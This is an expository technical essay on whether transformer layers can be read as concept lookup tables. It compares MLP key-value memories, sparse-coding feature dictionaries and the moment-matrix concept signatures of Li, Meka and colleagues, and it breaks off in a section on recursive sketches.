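# Concept lookup tables and feature dictionaries as accounts of transformer layers

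## Attention, MLP layers and two meanings of dictionary

The transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current large language models, is a stack of similar layers. Anyone with a copy of a model can read every number inside it, but researchers do not agree on how best to describe what a single layer does. One family of proposals describes the layer as a memory that gathers the parts of an input belonging to one concept and matches them against stored concepts. *Simple Mechanisms for Representing, Indexing and Manipulating Concepts* (Li, Meka and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest version and calls the store a dictionary. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, also use the word "dictionary", but for a large collection of vectors extracted from a trained model's internal activity. Is it useful to describe a transformer layer as a memory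 of known concepts? If so, is that memory the same thing as the dictionaries of interpretability research?

### The transformer block

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model first replaces each token with a vector, called its embedding, and then keeps one running vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. Every layer reads the stream through a matrix multiplication, computes something from it, and adds the result back. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer cannot overwrite the vector, but it can cancel earlier content by adding the negative of that content. The vector has a few hundred entries in small models and can have tens of thousands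 in large ones.

A transformer layer, or block, has two parts. An attention layer moves information between positions, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called the feed-forward layer, processes each position separately. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and gives the formulas for both parts.

For attention, the model multiplies the residual stream at each position by three learned matrices to get three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update one position, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position it may draw on (in a language model, itself and the earlier ones). The dot product is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. A function called softmax then exponentiates these scores and divides each by their total, which gives positive weights that sum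 to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The result is the average of the value vectors under those weights:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all positions as rows, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores moderate. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would make the softmax gradients too small to train on.

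A layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original base model had eight heads per layer, with keys of length 64. Elhage and colleagues point out that each head adds its output to the residual stream independently of the others, and that a head does two separate things. Its queries and keys determine which positions information comes from, while its value matrix and a final output matrix determine what information moves. A high attention weight therefore shows only that two positions matched under one learned comparison, which could concern grammar or word order as easily as a shared concept.

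The MLP layer takes the vector $x$ at one position and computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\max(0,\;xW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2$$

In the original model, the matrix $W_1$ expands a vector of 512 numbers into 2,048, the maximum (a function called ReLU) replaces negative values with zero, and $W_2$ maps the result back to 512 numbers. The 2,048 intermediate numbers are the activations of the layer's neurons. A ratio of four neurons to each residual stream dimension remained typical. MLP layers contain about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so they are an obvious place to look for a large store of concepts, if a transformer has one.

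### The MLP layer as a sum over neurons

In matrix form the MLP layer does not look much like a memory. It looks more like one after a change of notation. Write $k_i$ for the $i$-th column of $W_1$ and $v_i$ for the $i$-th row of $W_2$. Then, for a layer with $m$ neurons,

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=b_2+\sum_{i=1}^{m}a_i(x)\,v_i,\qquad a_i(x)=\max(0,\;x\cdot k_i+b_{1,i})$$

This is exactly the same function. Each neuron has an input vector $k_i$, which determines when it fires, and an output vector $v_i$, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. For example, if a neuron has a bias of −1 and the dot product of its input vector with $x$ is 3, its activation is 2 and it adds $2v_i$. If the dot product is 0.5, it adds nothing.

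*Locas* (Lu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes this sum as a "soft look-up table" in which each neuron is a memory slot, with $k_i$ as its key and $v_i$ as its value. Attention also has keys and values, but it computes them from the current text, whereas those of an MLP layer are weights, which ordinarily stay fixed after training. (*Locas* is a method for adding new slots while a model is in use.) The MLP layer also has no softmax, so its activations need not sum to one, and one neuron's activation does not reduce another's. An input may therefore activate no slots at all, or hundreds at different strengths, which is a look-up only in a loose sense. Any MLP layer can be rewritten this way, even one with random weights, so the algebra alone cannot show that the slots hold concepts.

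Most current models use a gated version of the layer, in which each neuron has two input vectors, $g_i$ and $k_i$. In one common form the activation is

$$a_i(x)=(x\cdot g_i)\,\mathrm{Swish}(x\cdot k_i)$$

where Swish is a smoothed relative of ReLU. The sum over neurons survives this change, as Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, make explicit. The lookup reading gets a little less tidy, though. An activation can now be negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its output vector. And it is no longer obvious which input vector is the key: Ye and colleagues give that name to the one inside the Swish function, Lu and colleagues to the one outside it.

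### Two kinds of dictionary

To a programmer, a dictionary is a set of key-value pairs. Python's documentation describes the set as unordered, with no key occurring twice, and adds that other languages call the same thing an associative memory or associative array. Looking up a key returns the one value stored under it, but only if the key matches exactly.

The other meaning comes from sparse coding. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) studied how cells in V1, a visual area of the cortex, might represent natural images. They described an image as a weighted sum of basic elements and focused mainly on overcomplete codes, which have more elements than the input has effective dimensions. The elements then overlap, and many different sums produce the same image. Preferring sparse sums, which have few nonzero weights, limits each sum to the elements needed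 for that image. Computer scientists call this problem dictionary learning because both the elements and the weights must be learned from the data.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the idea to the neuron activations of a small language model. They approximated each vector of activations $x$ as

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

where the $d_i$ are directions of length one, $b$ is a constant vector, and most of the weights $f_i(x)$ are zero for any given input. Nothing is filed under $d_i$. The direction is itself the entry, and what comes back for an input is a list of amounts. Interpretability's feature dictionaries are of this kind. Researchers obtain them by training auxiliary networks, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders, on a model's activations.

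A small example brings out the difference. Take three stored vectors in two dimensions, each of length one:

$$d_1=(1,\,0),\qquad d_2=(0,\,1),\qquad d_3=(0.6,\,0.8)$$

Let the input be $x=(2.2,\,1.6)$. Suppose first that a programmer's dictionary uses the three vectors as keys for entries A, B and C. The input equals none of the keys, so a strict lookup finds nothing. A table that allows inexact matches might return the entry whose key has the largest dot product with $x$. The dot products are 2.2, 1.6 and 2.6, so it returns C. Nobody could recover $x$ from that single entry.

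Sparse coding returns the amounts 1, 0 and 2, because

$$1\cdot(1,\,0)+2\cdot(0.6,\,0.8)=(2.2,\,1.6)$$

The sum $2.2\,d_1+1.6\,d_2$ also gives $x$ exactly, and it also uses two vectors. A common rule is to choose the sum with the smaller total weight, here 3 rather than 3.8. Such choices always exist when the dictionary has more vectors than the space has dimensions, so the result depends on the sparsity rule as well as the dictionary.

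If three MLP neurons have these same three vectors as their input vectors and zero biases, their activations are the dot products, and the second neuron fires at 1.6 even though $d_2$ has no part in the sparse code. A bias of −1.6 on every neuron stops the second neuron from firing, but the activations are then 0.6, 0 and 1.0, so the right two neurons fire by the wrong amounts. Classical sparse coding sets all the amounts jointly, while each neuron uses only its own dot product, as in a sparse autoencoder.

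An MLP layer resembles both kinds of dictionary. It stores values that differ from its keys, as a programmer's dictionary does, and returns a weighted sum of vectors, as in sparse coding. Ye and colleagues write that it "inherently performs the same operation as SAEs", which is a fair description of the arithmetic. But an autoencoder's sum is meant to reconstruct the input vector, while an MLP layer's sum adds new content to the residual stream.

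### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

Interpretability researchers look for more directions than there are dimensions because they suspect that models use more. A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, usually as a direction in its activation space. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions or neurons by letting their directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, it stored more of them in overlapping directions. This overlap causes interference, where a readout along one direction also picks up its neighbours, as the second neuron did in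 the example above. A nonlinear readout can suppress small, rare interference, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that it also shrinks the values that should remain, as the bias of −1.6 did.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe one that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If every neuron is a slot in a table, it is hard to name the one concept this neuron stands for. Superposition would explain such neurons, since a layer with more features than neurons must use some neurons for several features, as *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* explains. But polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a single on-off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together, each followed by a different next token. If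 the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to $\ln 2$, about 0.69, so training would favour the polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

The extent of superposition in real language models is less clear. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) finds strong superposition in them, in quantitative agreement with its toy model, while the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still calls it a hypothesis. These positions may not conflict as much as they seem to, because overlap between vectors is easy to measure, but counting a model's features requires knowing what its features are. Elhage and colleagues offered three working definitions of "feature" without committing to any.

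### The analogy as three claims

In the scheme of Li and colleagues, attention groups inputs that belong to the same concept. The MLP layer then detects the concept by computing its signature, a matrix that records which polynomial equations the grouped points satisfy. Finally, the layer looks for a match in a table of known concepts' signatures. These are separate claims about transformers, and one could be true even if the others are false. Standard transformers have no such table, so Li and colleagues add one to every layer. Applying the analogy to existing models requires finding the table somewhere else, most likely in the weights of the MLP layer, which would then have to both detect concepts and store their signatures.

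## Representing a concept by its moment statistics

Each entry in the table that Li and colleagues propose is a signature, which is a matrix computed from example points. A point here is any vector, such as the position and colour of one pixel. Li and colleagues start from the intuition that a concept is a collection of objects with shared properties, and they treat each property as a polynomial equation. A concept is then the set of all points that satisfy a list of these equations. For example, the unit circle is the set of solutions of $x_1^2+x_2^2-1=0$. The method has to recover the equations from a sample of points.

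### From points to equations

A polynomial is linear in its coefficients, even though it is nonlinear in the point, so linear algebra is enough to find the equations. Let a feature map $\phi$ list every monomial up to a chosen degree. For points in the plane and degree two, $\phi(x)$ is the six-number vector $(1, x_1, x_2, x_1^2, x_1x_2, x_2^2)$.

Every polynomial of degree two or less is a dot product $p\cdot\phi(x)$, where $p$ holds its six coefficients. The polynomial $x_1^2+x_2^2-1$, for instance, has the coefficient vector $w=(-1,0,0,1,0,1)$. Given points $x_1,\dots,x_N$, Li and colleagues compute the moment matrix

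$$M(X)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi(x_i)\,\phi(x_i)^{\top}$$

Its entries are averages of products of monomials, which statisticians call moments. Multiplying by a coefficient vector on both sides gives

$$p^{\top}M(X)\,p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(p\cdot\phi(x_i)\big)^2$$

The right-hand side is the mean squared value of the polynomial over the points. An average of squares is zero only if every square is zero, so $p^{\top}Mp=0$ exactly when the polynomial is zero at every point. Since $M$ has no negative eigenvalues, $p^{\top}Mp=0$ is equivalent to $Mp=0$. The null space of $M$ (the vectors that $M$ maps to zero) therefore consists of exactly the coefficient vectors of the polynomial equations, up to the chosen degree, that all the points satisfy.

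This fact was known before it was applied to concepts. *Learning Algebraic Varieties from Samples* (2018) states it for the matrix whose rows are the $\phi(x_i)$, which has the same null space, and gives an example in nine variables. In that example, the null space gives 20 independent quadratic equations. Their meaning is not obvious, but their solutions are the 3 × 3 matrices that represent rotations of three-dimensional space.

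To turn the null space into a single object, take perpendicular vectors $u_1,\dots,u_q$ of length one that span it, and set $T(X)=\sum_j u_ju_j^{\top}$. This matrix is the projector onto the null space, and it does not depend on which spanning vectors one picks. The membership test for a new point $x$ is whether

$$\phi(x)^{\top}\,T\,\phi(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{q}\big(u_j\cdot\phi(x)\big)^2=0$$

The sum is zero if $x$ satisfies all the equations and positive otherwise. The signature of Li and colleagues is a triple of $M$, $T$ and a version of $T$ that tolerates small errors. $T$ is the natural one to store in a table because, unlike $M$, it does not depend on where on the curve the sample fell, provided that the sample is varied enough.

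### The unit circle

For points spread evenly around the unit circle, the first row of $M$ is $(1,0,0,\tfrac12,0,\tfrac12)$. Its dot product with $w$ is $-1+\tfrac12+\tfrac12=0$, and the other five rows also give zero. No other equation of degree two holds on the circle, apart from multiples of this one. The length of $w$ is $\sqrt3$, so

$$T=\frac{ww^{\top}}{3},\qquad \phi(x)^{\top}T\phi(x)=\frac{(x_1^2+x_2^2-1)^2}{3}$$

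The point $(0.6,\,0.8)$ lies on the circle and scores 0. The point $(2,\,0)$ scores $3^2/3=3$. The centre scores only $1/3$, although it is as far from the circle as $(2,\,0)$ is, so the size of a nonzero score is a poor guide to distance. (In their lemma on the circle, Li and colleagues write the signature as $I-ww^{\top}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. That does not fit their own definition, and it would give the point $(0.6,\,0.8)$ a score of about 2.77.)

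Some simple sets have no useful signature. Only the zero polynomial vanishes on a whole filled disc, so the disc's $T$ is the zero matrix and every point in the plane passes the test. A semicircle has the same $T$ as the full circle because, as González-Sanz, Mordant and colleagues (2025) note in *Estimation of Algebraic Sets*, the full circle is the smallest set defined by polynomial equations that contains it. $M$ still contains some information about which part of that set the points covered, which a table that kept only $T$ would lose. *Recovering Lower-Dimensional Semialgebraic Support of a Measure from its Moments* (2026) extracts this information with the Christoffel function, which uses the nonzero eigenvalues of $M$.

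### Why a short arc is enough, without noise

Any five distinct points on the circle determine its signature at degree two, however close together they are. Two different curves of degree two meet in at most four points unless they share a component, so any equation of degree two that holds at five points of the circle must be a multiple of the circle's equation. Four points are too few because they also satisfy other equations of degree two. For example, the points $(\pm1,0)$ and $(0,\pm1)$ satisfy $x_1x_2=0$ as well as the circle's equation, and a test based on both equations accepts only those four points.

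Li and colleagues' general condition is that the samples are non-degenerate, meaning that monomials that are linearly independent over the whole manifold remain so over the sampled region. For a connected manifold described by analytic functions, even a tiny patch meets this condition, because a polynomial that vanishes on the patch vanishes everywhere on the manifold. A patch of a concept made of separate pieces may not. If the concept is a pair of crossing lines and all the points come from one of them, the signature describes only that line.

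The chosen degree also matters. Li and colleagues observe that for any $k$ points, some polynomial of degree $2k$ vanishes only at those points (for example, the product of the squared distances to them). With monomials up to degree ten, a signature computed from five points on the circle therefore overfits, accepting those five points and rejecting the rest of the circle. Recovering the circle at degree $g$ takes $2g+1$ points, which is 5 at degree two and 21 at degree ten. As points are added, the rank of $M$ also stops growing at $2g+1$. *Data analysis from empirical moments and the Christoffel function* (2018) shows that the growth of this rank with the degree reveals the dimension of the underlying set. For a curve, the growth should be linear.

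### What noise does to the signature

González-Sanz and colleagues prove that if Gaussian noise moves the points in every direction, then with enough points no nonzero polynomial of the chosen degree vanishes at all of them. The exact $T$ is then the zero matrix, so every input passes the membership test. To allow approximate membership, Li and colleagues include all eigenvectors of $M$ whose eigenvalues are at most a threshold $\epsilon$.

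That threshold is hard to choose well. For many points spread evenly around the unit circle, adding noise with standard deviation 0.4 in each direction (the level González-Sanz and colleagues use in their illustrations) raises the smallest eigenvalue of $M$ from 0 to about 0.18. The threshold $\epsilon$ must then be at least that large to retain any equation. But without noise, the false equation $x_1x_2=0$ has an eigenvalue of only 0.125, so the same threshold would admit it. Scale causes a similar problem. *Gradient Boosts the Approximate Vanishing Ideal* (2019) describes "spurious vanishing", in which a polynomial is close to zero at a point only because its coefficients are tiny. Using eigenvectors of length one prevents this, but small inputs have much the same effect. On a circle of radius 0.1, for example, $x_1x_2$ never exceeds 0.005.

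Even with the right threshold, the recovered equation is biased, and collecting more points does not remove the bias. It arises because $M$ contains squares and fourth powers, and the square of the noise has a positive average even when the noise itself averages to zero. In the example above, the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue describes a circle of radius about 1.27 instead of 1. With noise of 0.1, the radius is about 1.02.

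Short arcs are much worse. Points within ten degrees of $(1,0)$ on either side obey $x_1^2+x_2^2-1=0$ exactly, but they also obey $(x_1-1)^2=0$, the equation of a vertical line, to within 0.00024. With noise of only 0.01, the typical error in the circle's equation becomes 0.02, while the line's is about 0.00025. After scaling both coefficient vectors to length one, the false equation still fits about a hundred times better than the true one. This is a known problem in circle fitting. Al-Sharadqah and Chernov (2009), in *Error analysis for circle fitting algorithms*, note that every circle-fitting algorithm finds the circle when the points lie exactly on it, but that the simplest algebraic method is heavily biased toward small circles when the points are noisy and come from an incomplete arc.

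González-Sanz and colleagues correct the bias by deriving a formula for the average amount that noise adds to each entry of $M$, subtracting it, and then looking for eigenvalues near zero. The error in the recovered equations shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. However, the correction requires the covariance of the noise, which they assume is known. Choosing too high a degree can also spoil the result. At degree two, for example, the line $x_1=0$ also satisfies $x_1^2=0$. If a small error turns this second equation into $x_1^2+1/N=0$, no real point satisfies all the equations, however large $N$ becomes. As a remedy, González-Sanz and colleagues accept all points where the polynomials are nearly zero.

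A trained network's activations are unlikely to lie exactly on low-degree curves, and the network is not given a noise covariance. The exact results are therefore best read as showing that the representation is coherent, not that a layer could compute it reliably.

### The size of a signature

The direct construction is expensive in many dimensions. A vector of 512 numbers, the width of the original transformer, has 131,841 monomials of degree two or less, so its $M$ has about 17 billion entries. Li and colleagues prove a bound that does not depend on the width. Suppose a concept has $k$ dimensions, and polynomials of degree $r$ in $k$ parameters generate all of its points. A signature of size

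$$r^{\tilde O(k^2)}$$

is then enough, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The proof first applies a random projection to a space whose dimension is roughly proportional to $k$, which approximately preserves distances. The equations of the projected concept have degree at most about $r^k$, and counting the monomials up to that degree gives the bound. The test is now correct only with high probability, since an unlucky projection can place an outside point on the concept.

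The bound grows very quickly with $k$ because $k$ is squared in the exponent. Ignoring the hidden factors and setting $r=2$, the bound is 16 for two dimensions, about 34 million for five, and about $10^{30}$ for ten. Some concepts need far less than this upper bound. A flat ten-dimensional subspace, for instance, satisfies linear equations that fit in a modest matrix. But for curved concepts, the theorem guarantees a compact signature only when $k$ is very small, and a concept such as "dog" presumably varies in many more than five ways. Li and colleagues say they have in mind small constant values of $k$ and of the degree, and that rich concepts should come from combining simple ones. In the abstract of their January 2026 revision, they apply the definition to "a simple primitive concept".

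The main example Li and colleagues use, a circle, falls outside the theorem. No polynomials $x_1(t)$ and $x_2(t)$ trace out a circle, because the highest powers of $t$ in $x_1^2+x_2^2$ cannot cancel. The usual description of a circle uses sine and cosine. For functions of that kind, they give a separate result: polynomial equations hold approximately, with an error that falls as the degree of the equations rises.

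### Intersecting concepts

A point that belongs to two concepts obeys the equations of both. To find the signature of the overlap, Li and colleagues define $F(U)=I-T(U)$, which removes from a vector everything in the null space of concept $U$, and then apply the two operations in turn many times:

$$F(U_1\cap U_2)=\big(F(U_1)\,F(U_2)\big)^{\infty}$$

Repeating the two projections in turn preserves the part of a vector that both leave unchanged and shrinks the rest toward zero. Take the unit circle and the line $x_2=0$, which meet at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. At degree two, the line satisfies three independent equations, $x_2=0$, $x_1x_2=0$ and $x_2^2=0$, and the circle adds a fourth. One projection partly undoes the other because $x_2^2$ also appears in the circle's equation. Each round cuts the unwanted part to a third, so five rounds leave about 0.4% of it. The remaining space is two-dimensional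 and spanned by $\phi(1,0)$ and $\phi(-1,0)$, as expected from the two intersection points.

The formula is exact for flat subspaces with linear features. Li and colleagues extend it to curved concepts in one sentence, but it is not always exact for these. If the line is replaced with a second unit circle, centred at $(1,0)$, the circles cross at two points. Subtracting the formula's result from $I$ gives a $T$ matrix that contains only two independent equations, those of the two circles. The $T$ matrix computed directly from the two crossing points would contain four, because it would also include products such as $x_1(2x_1-1)=0$. The two matrices differ, although the same points pass the membership test with either. A table that matches only identical signatures would therefore fail to match the overlap to a concept it already holds.

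One can instead search the table for similar signatures by multiplying corresponding entries and adding the products. For flat concepts, this sum works well when computed from the $F$ matrices, because it is at least the dimension of the overlap but averages only $k^2/d$ for two random $k$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space. For curved concepts, similar signatures mean similar equations, but the concepts may share no members. Circles of radius 1 and 2 around the same centre have no point in common, yet the similarity of their $T$ matrices is $2/3$, compared with 1 for identical circles.

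### Recovering atomic concepts from unions

Li and colleagues also claim that a dictionary of simple concepts can emerge from complicated ones. They assume that every observed concept is a union of a few hidden atomic concepts, each of which is a subspace. Their two-sentence proof is that the signatures of two concepts give the signature of their intersection, so repeated intersection yields the atoms. For example, intersecting $A\cup B$ with $A\cup C$ should leave $A$, plus anything that $B$ and $C$ share.

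The argument needs at least two further conditions. First, the observed unions must separate the atoms. If $A$ and $B$ only ever occur together, no sequence of intersections can separate them, even if each union contains few atoms.

Second, the features must be of high enough degree. Linear features cannot represent a union of two lines through the origin, only the plane that contains both. Consider four atoms in three dimensions, the lines through the origin in the directions

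$$a=(1,0,0),\quad b=(0,1,0),\quad c=(0,0,1),\quad e=(1,1,1)$$

Linear features recover the plane $x_3=0$ from the union of the first two lines, and the plane $x_1=x_2$ from the union of the last two. These planes intersect in the line through $(1,1,0)$, which is not an atom, whereas the true unions share only the origin. This problem becomes more likely as the number of atoms grows beyond the number of dimensions, as in superposition.

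Quadratic features fix this example, because the first union then also obeys $x_1x_2=0$. In general, according to *Generalized Principal Component Analysis (GPCA)* (2012), polynomials of degree $n$ can represent a union of $n$ subspaces. GPCA separates the subspaces by taking derivatives of those polynomials at a point in each subspace, which give the directions perpendicular to it, rather than by relying on intersections. For the two axes of the plane, the polynomial is $x_1x_2$ and its derivative is $(x_2,\,x_1)$. At the point $(1,0)$ this equals $(0,1)$, which is perpendicular to the first axis. The method can split a single union even if its parts never occur separately. The conclusion of Li and colleagues is therefore plausible, but it requires higher-degree features and either suitably varied unions or a different procedure.

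### Signatures of signatures

A signature is itself a list of numbers, so it can serve as a point in a further round of the same construction. Li and colleagues use this to get from particular circles to the general concept of a circle around the origin. The circle of radius $r$ has the coefficient vector $w_r=(-r^2,0,0,1,0,1)$, and under their definition its signature is

$$T_r=\frac{w_rw_r^{\top}}{2+r^4}$$

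Apart from signs and zeros, the 36 entries of this matrix take only three values:

$$z_0=\frac{1}{2+r^4},\qquad z_1=\frac{r^2}{2+r^4},\qquad z_2=\frac{r^4}{2+r^4}$$

As $r$ changes, these values trace a curve defined by $z_1^2=z_0z_2$ and $2z_0+z_2=1$. (Li and colleagues omit the division by $2+r^4$, so their second equation is $z_0=1$, but the argument is otherwise the same.) The curve again has one dimension and degree two, so five circles of different radius are enough to determine it. A circle of radius 3 that was not among the five then passes the second-level test, because its values, $1/83$, $9/83$ and $81/83$, satisfy both equations. An ellipse or a circle centred elsewhere fails the test.

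Li and colleagues apply the same idea to images. Rotating an image moves its moments along a smooth curve, and the signature of that curve is the same for every rotated copy. They also treat a direction of motion shared by several objects as the intersection of the signatures of their paths.

Signatures grow quickly with each level. The 36 entries of a circle's signature have 703 monomials of degree two or less, so the second-level signature is a 703 × 703 matrix, with about 494,000 entries. A third level built the same way would need more than 120 billion monomials. Random projection can reduce these numbers, but only if the signatures at each level vary in very few ways, as those of the concentric circles do.

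## Layers that group inputs and match them to a dictionary

A signature describes one concept only if all the points it is computed from belong to that concept. In the circle example they did by construction, but a layer that receives a mixed stream of inputs first has to sort them by concept, which Li and colleagues' design does with attention.

### The layer of Li and colleagues

Each layer keeps a list of $m$ past signatures. In the first layer these are simply the $m$ most recent inputs, as plain vectors. When a new input $x_t$ arrives, every layer $\ell$ in turn takes the same steps:

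1. It compares its own signature for $x_t$ with the signatures on its list. The measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by both their lengths.
2. It selects the $K$ signatures with the highest scores.
3. It treats those $K$ signatures as points and computes their joint signature.
4. It passes the result up as the next layer's signature for $x_t$. The result also goes to the front of the next layer's list, and the oldest entry drops out.

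If $K$ is 5 and all five selected inputs lie on one circle, the second layer receives the signature of that circle. If the second layer then groups the signatures of several concentric circles, the third layer receives the general concept.

Li and colleagues also add the table of known signatures to every layer, but their procedure includes only the list of recent signatures. They do not specify how close a match must be, what the layer does with a match, or when to store a signature permanently. A layer that followed this procedure exactly would lose each signature $m$ inputs after storing it.

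In the scheme of Li and colleagues, the MLP layer computes the signatures but does not store them. Its weights are mostly random, so they contain no information about circles or dogs. The claim that the MLP layer is itself the lookup table is different, because it places the concepts in the trained weights. Finding a neuron whose weights encode a particular concept would support that claim, but not the scheme of Li and colleagues. If anything, it would suggest that their extra table is unnecessary.

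The paper is theoretical. Li and colleagues train no model with these layers and describe the mapping to transformers as intuitive, so readers have to judge how well it fits by looking at the mathematics.

### What cosine similarity can group

The argument that attention groups points by concept rests on a proposition about crowding. Given enough points on a $k$-dimensional manifold, some $N$ of them must have pairwise cosine similarities of at least $1-\varepsilon$. "Enough" means a number on the order of

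$$N\left(\frac{\log k}{\varepsilon}\right)^{k}$$

The proof uses the pigeonhole principle. For example, if a circle is divided into 45 arcs of 8 degrees each, any two points in the same arc have a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, and among 181 points, some arc must contain at least five. The required number of points grows quickly with the dimension. For $k=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula gives about $4\times10^{13}$ points per member of the group, ignoring constants.

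The proposition concerns one manifold at a time. It shows that close groups exist, but not that an input's nearest neighbours come from its own manifold. For example, take circles of radius 1 and 2 around the origin, and let the input be $(1,0)$. The point $(0.6,\,0.8)$ lies on the same circle and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the input. The point $(2,0)$ lies on the other circle but has a similarity of 1, because cosine similarity ignores length. Li and colleagues mention comparing points after applying the feature map $\phi$, but with the degree-two map the point on the other circle is still more similar to the input, at 0.88 compared with 0.68.

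Cosine similarity does better when concepts occupy unrelated directions. The cosine between two random vectors typically has a magnitude of about 0.7 if they lie in the same plane, but only about 0.04 in 512 dimensions. If every concept were a randomly oriented plane in that larger space, the highest scores would mostly go to points from the right plane. Li and colleagues have a similar comparison in mind, between random points on a manifold and random points in the whole space. The argument is weaker for similar concepts, whose directions are presumably related.

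Good grouping by this measure also makes the next step harder. The $K$ most similar points on a circle form a short arc, and noise damages the signatures of short arcs most. Li and colleagues suggest that different attention heads could group at different scales. This might help, but a wider group is more likely to include points from other concepts.

### Fitting the signature into a transformer block

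To compute a signature with neurons, Li and colleagues give each neuron $j$ a random Gaussian input vector $r_j$ and a square activation. The neuron computes $(x_i\cdot r_j)^2$ for every point in the group, and the layer then averages over the group:

$$\hat G_j=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N (x_i\cdot r_j)^2=r_j^{\top}M\,r_j$$

Here $M$ is the average of $x_ix_i^{\top}$, which is the moment matrix for linear features. Each neuron thus measures $M$ along one random direction. In Li and colleagues' Theorem 6.1, averaging $r_jr_j^{\top}\hat G_j$ over many neurons and subtracting a multiple of the identity matrix recovers all of $M$. Squaring $\hat G_j$ in a second layer gives $M^2$ in a similar way, and further layers give higher powers.

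The idea is sound, but the constants in the theorem are wrong. For a symmetric $M$ and a standard Gaussian vector $r$ of length $d$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[rr^{\top}(r^{\top}Mr)\big]=2M+\mathrm{tr}(M)\,I$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(M)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. Li and colleagues subtract $(d+1)I$ and state that $M$ remains. Their proof scales the inputs so that each diagonal entry of $M$ is 1, which makes the trace equal to $d$. The subtraction therefore leaves $2M-I$, a matrix with the right diagonal and doubled off-diagonal entries.

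This error can create equations that do not hold. Suppose that

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad 2M-I=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix $M$ has no null space, so the points satisfy no linear equation. But the matrix $2M-I$ maps $(1,-1)$ to zero, which would mean that every point satisfies $x_1=x_2$. Subtracting $\mathrm{tr}(M)I$ and halving the result fixes this. The formula for $M^2$ needs a similar correction, because the correct multiple of the identity depends not only on $d$ but also on $\mathrm{tr}(M^2)$, which varies with the data.

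A bigger difficulty is the order of operations. The construction squares each input and then averages the squares, whereas a standard transformer block averages in its attention layer and then applies its MLP layer. For the inputs $+1$ and $-1$, the mean of the squares is 1, but the square of the mean is 0. Opposite inputs cancel before the MLP layer can process them. Two standard blocks can implement the construction if the MLP layer of the first squares the vector at each position and the attention layer of the second groups the positions and averages the squares. However, no single layer then both groups the inputs and computes their signature.

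The square activation is a minor obstacle, because two neurons in the gated layers of current models can compute it exactly. If $z=x\cdot r$, a neuron with $r$ as both of its input vectors computes $z\,\mathrm{Swish}(z)=z^2/(1+e^{-z})$, and a neuron with $-r$ as both computes $z^2/(1+e^{z})$. The two activations add up to $z^2$.

The size of $M$ is a harder problem. For vectors of 512 numbers, $M$ has 131,328 independent entries, so a fixed projection needs at least that many neurons to recover an arbitrary $M$. The original transformer had 2,048 neurons in each MLP layer. In the two-block version, the squares must also pass through a residual stream of 512 numbers, which can hold the moment matrix of at most 31 variables even if it carries nothing else. These linear features also describe only flat concepts that pass through the origin.

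After computing $M$, the network must still isolate its null space. A high power of $M$ has the same null space but does not isolate it. One way to do so is to divide $M$ by its largest eigenvalue, subtract the result from $I$, and square repeatedly, which leaves the null space unchanged and shrinks everything else. For the unit circle with degree-two features, reducing the false equation $x_1x_2=0$ to below 1% takes six squarings. If each MLP layer performed one squaring, a single signature would require six MLP layers for this step. A standard transformer could perhaps approximate signatures of very simple concepts over several layers, but its blocks are unlikely to match the layers of Li and colleagues one-to-one.

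### Sketches as records of concepts

The signature was a late addition to a longer project. Rina Panigrahy, one of Li's co-authors, had been working on memories for neural networks at Google Research for several years. In the earlier papers, the entries in the memory are compressed records of what a network computed, called sketches.

Ghazi, Panigrahy and Wang (2019), in *Recursive Sketches for Modular Deep Learning*, start from a modular network, in which separate small networks detect edges, faces, cats and so on. Each module that fires outputs a vector $x_i$ describing the attributes of its object, such as the size of a cat. In the simplest version of the method, every module has its own random rotation matrix $R_i$, and the sketch of a scene is

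$$s=\sum_i w_i R_i x_i$$

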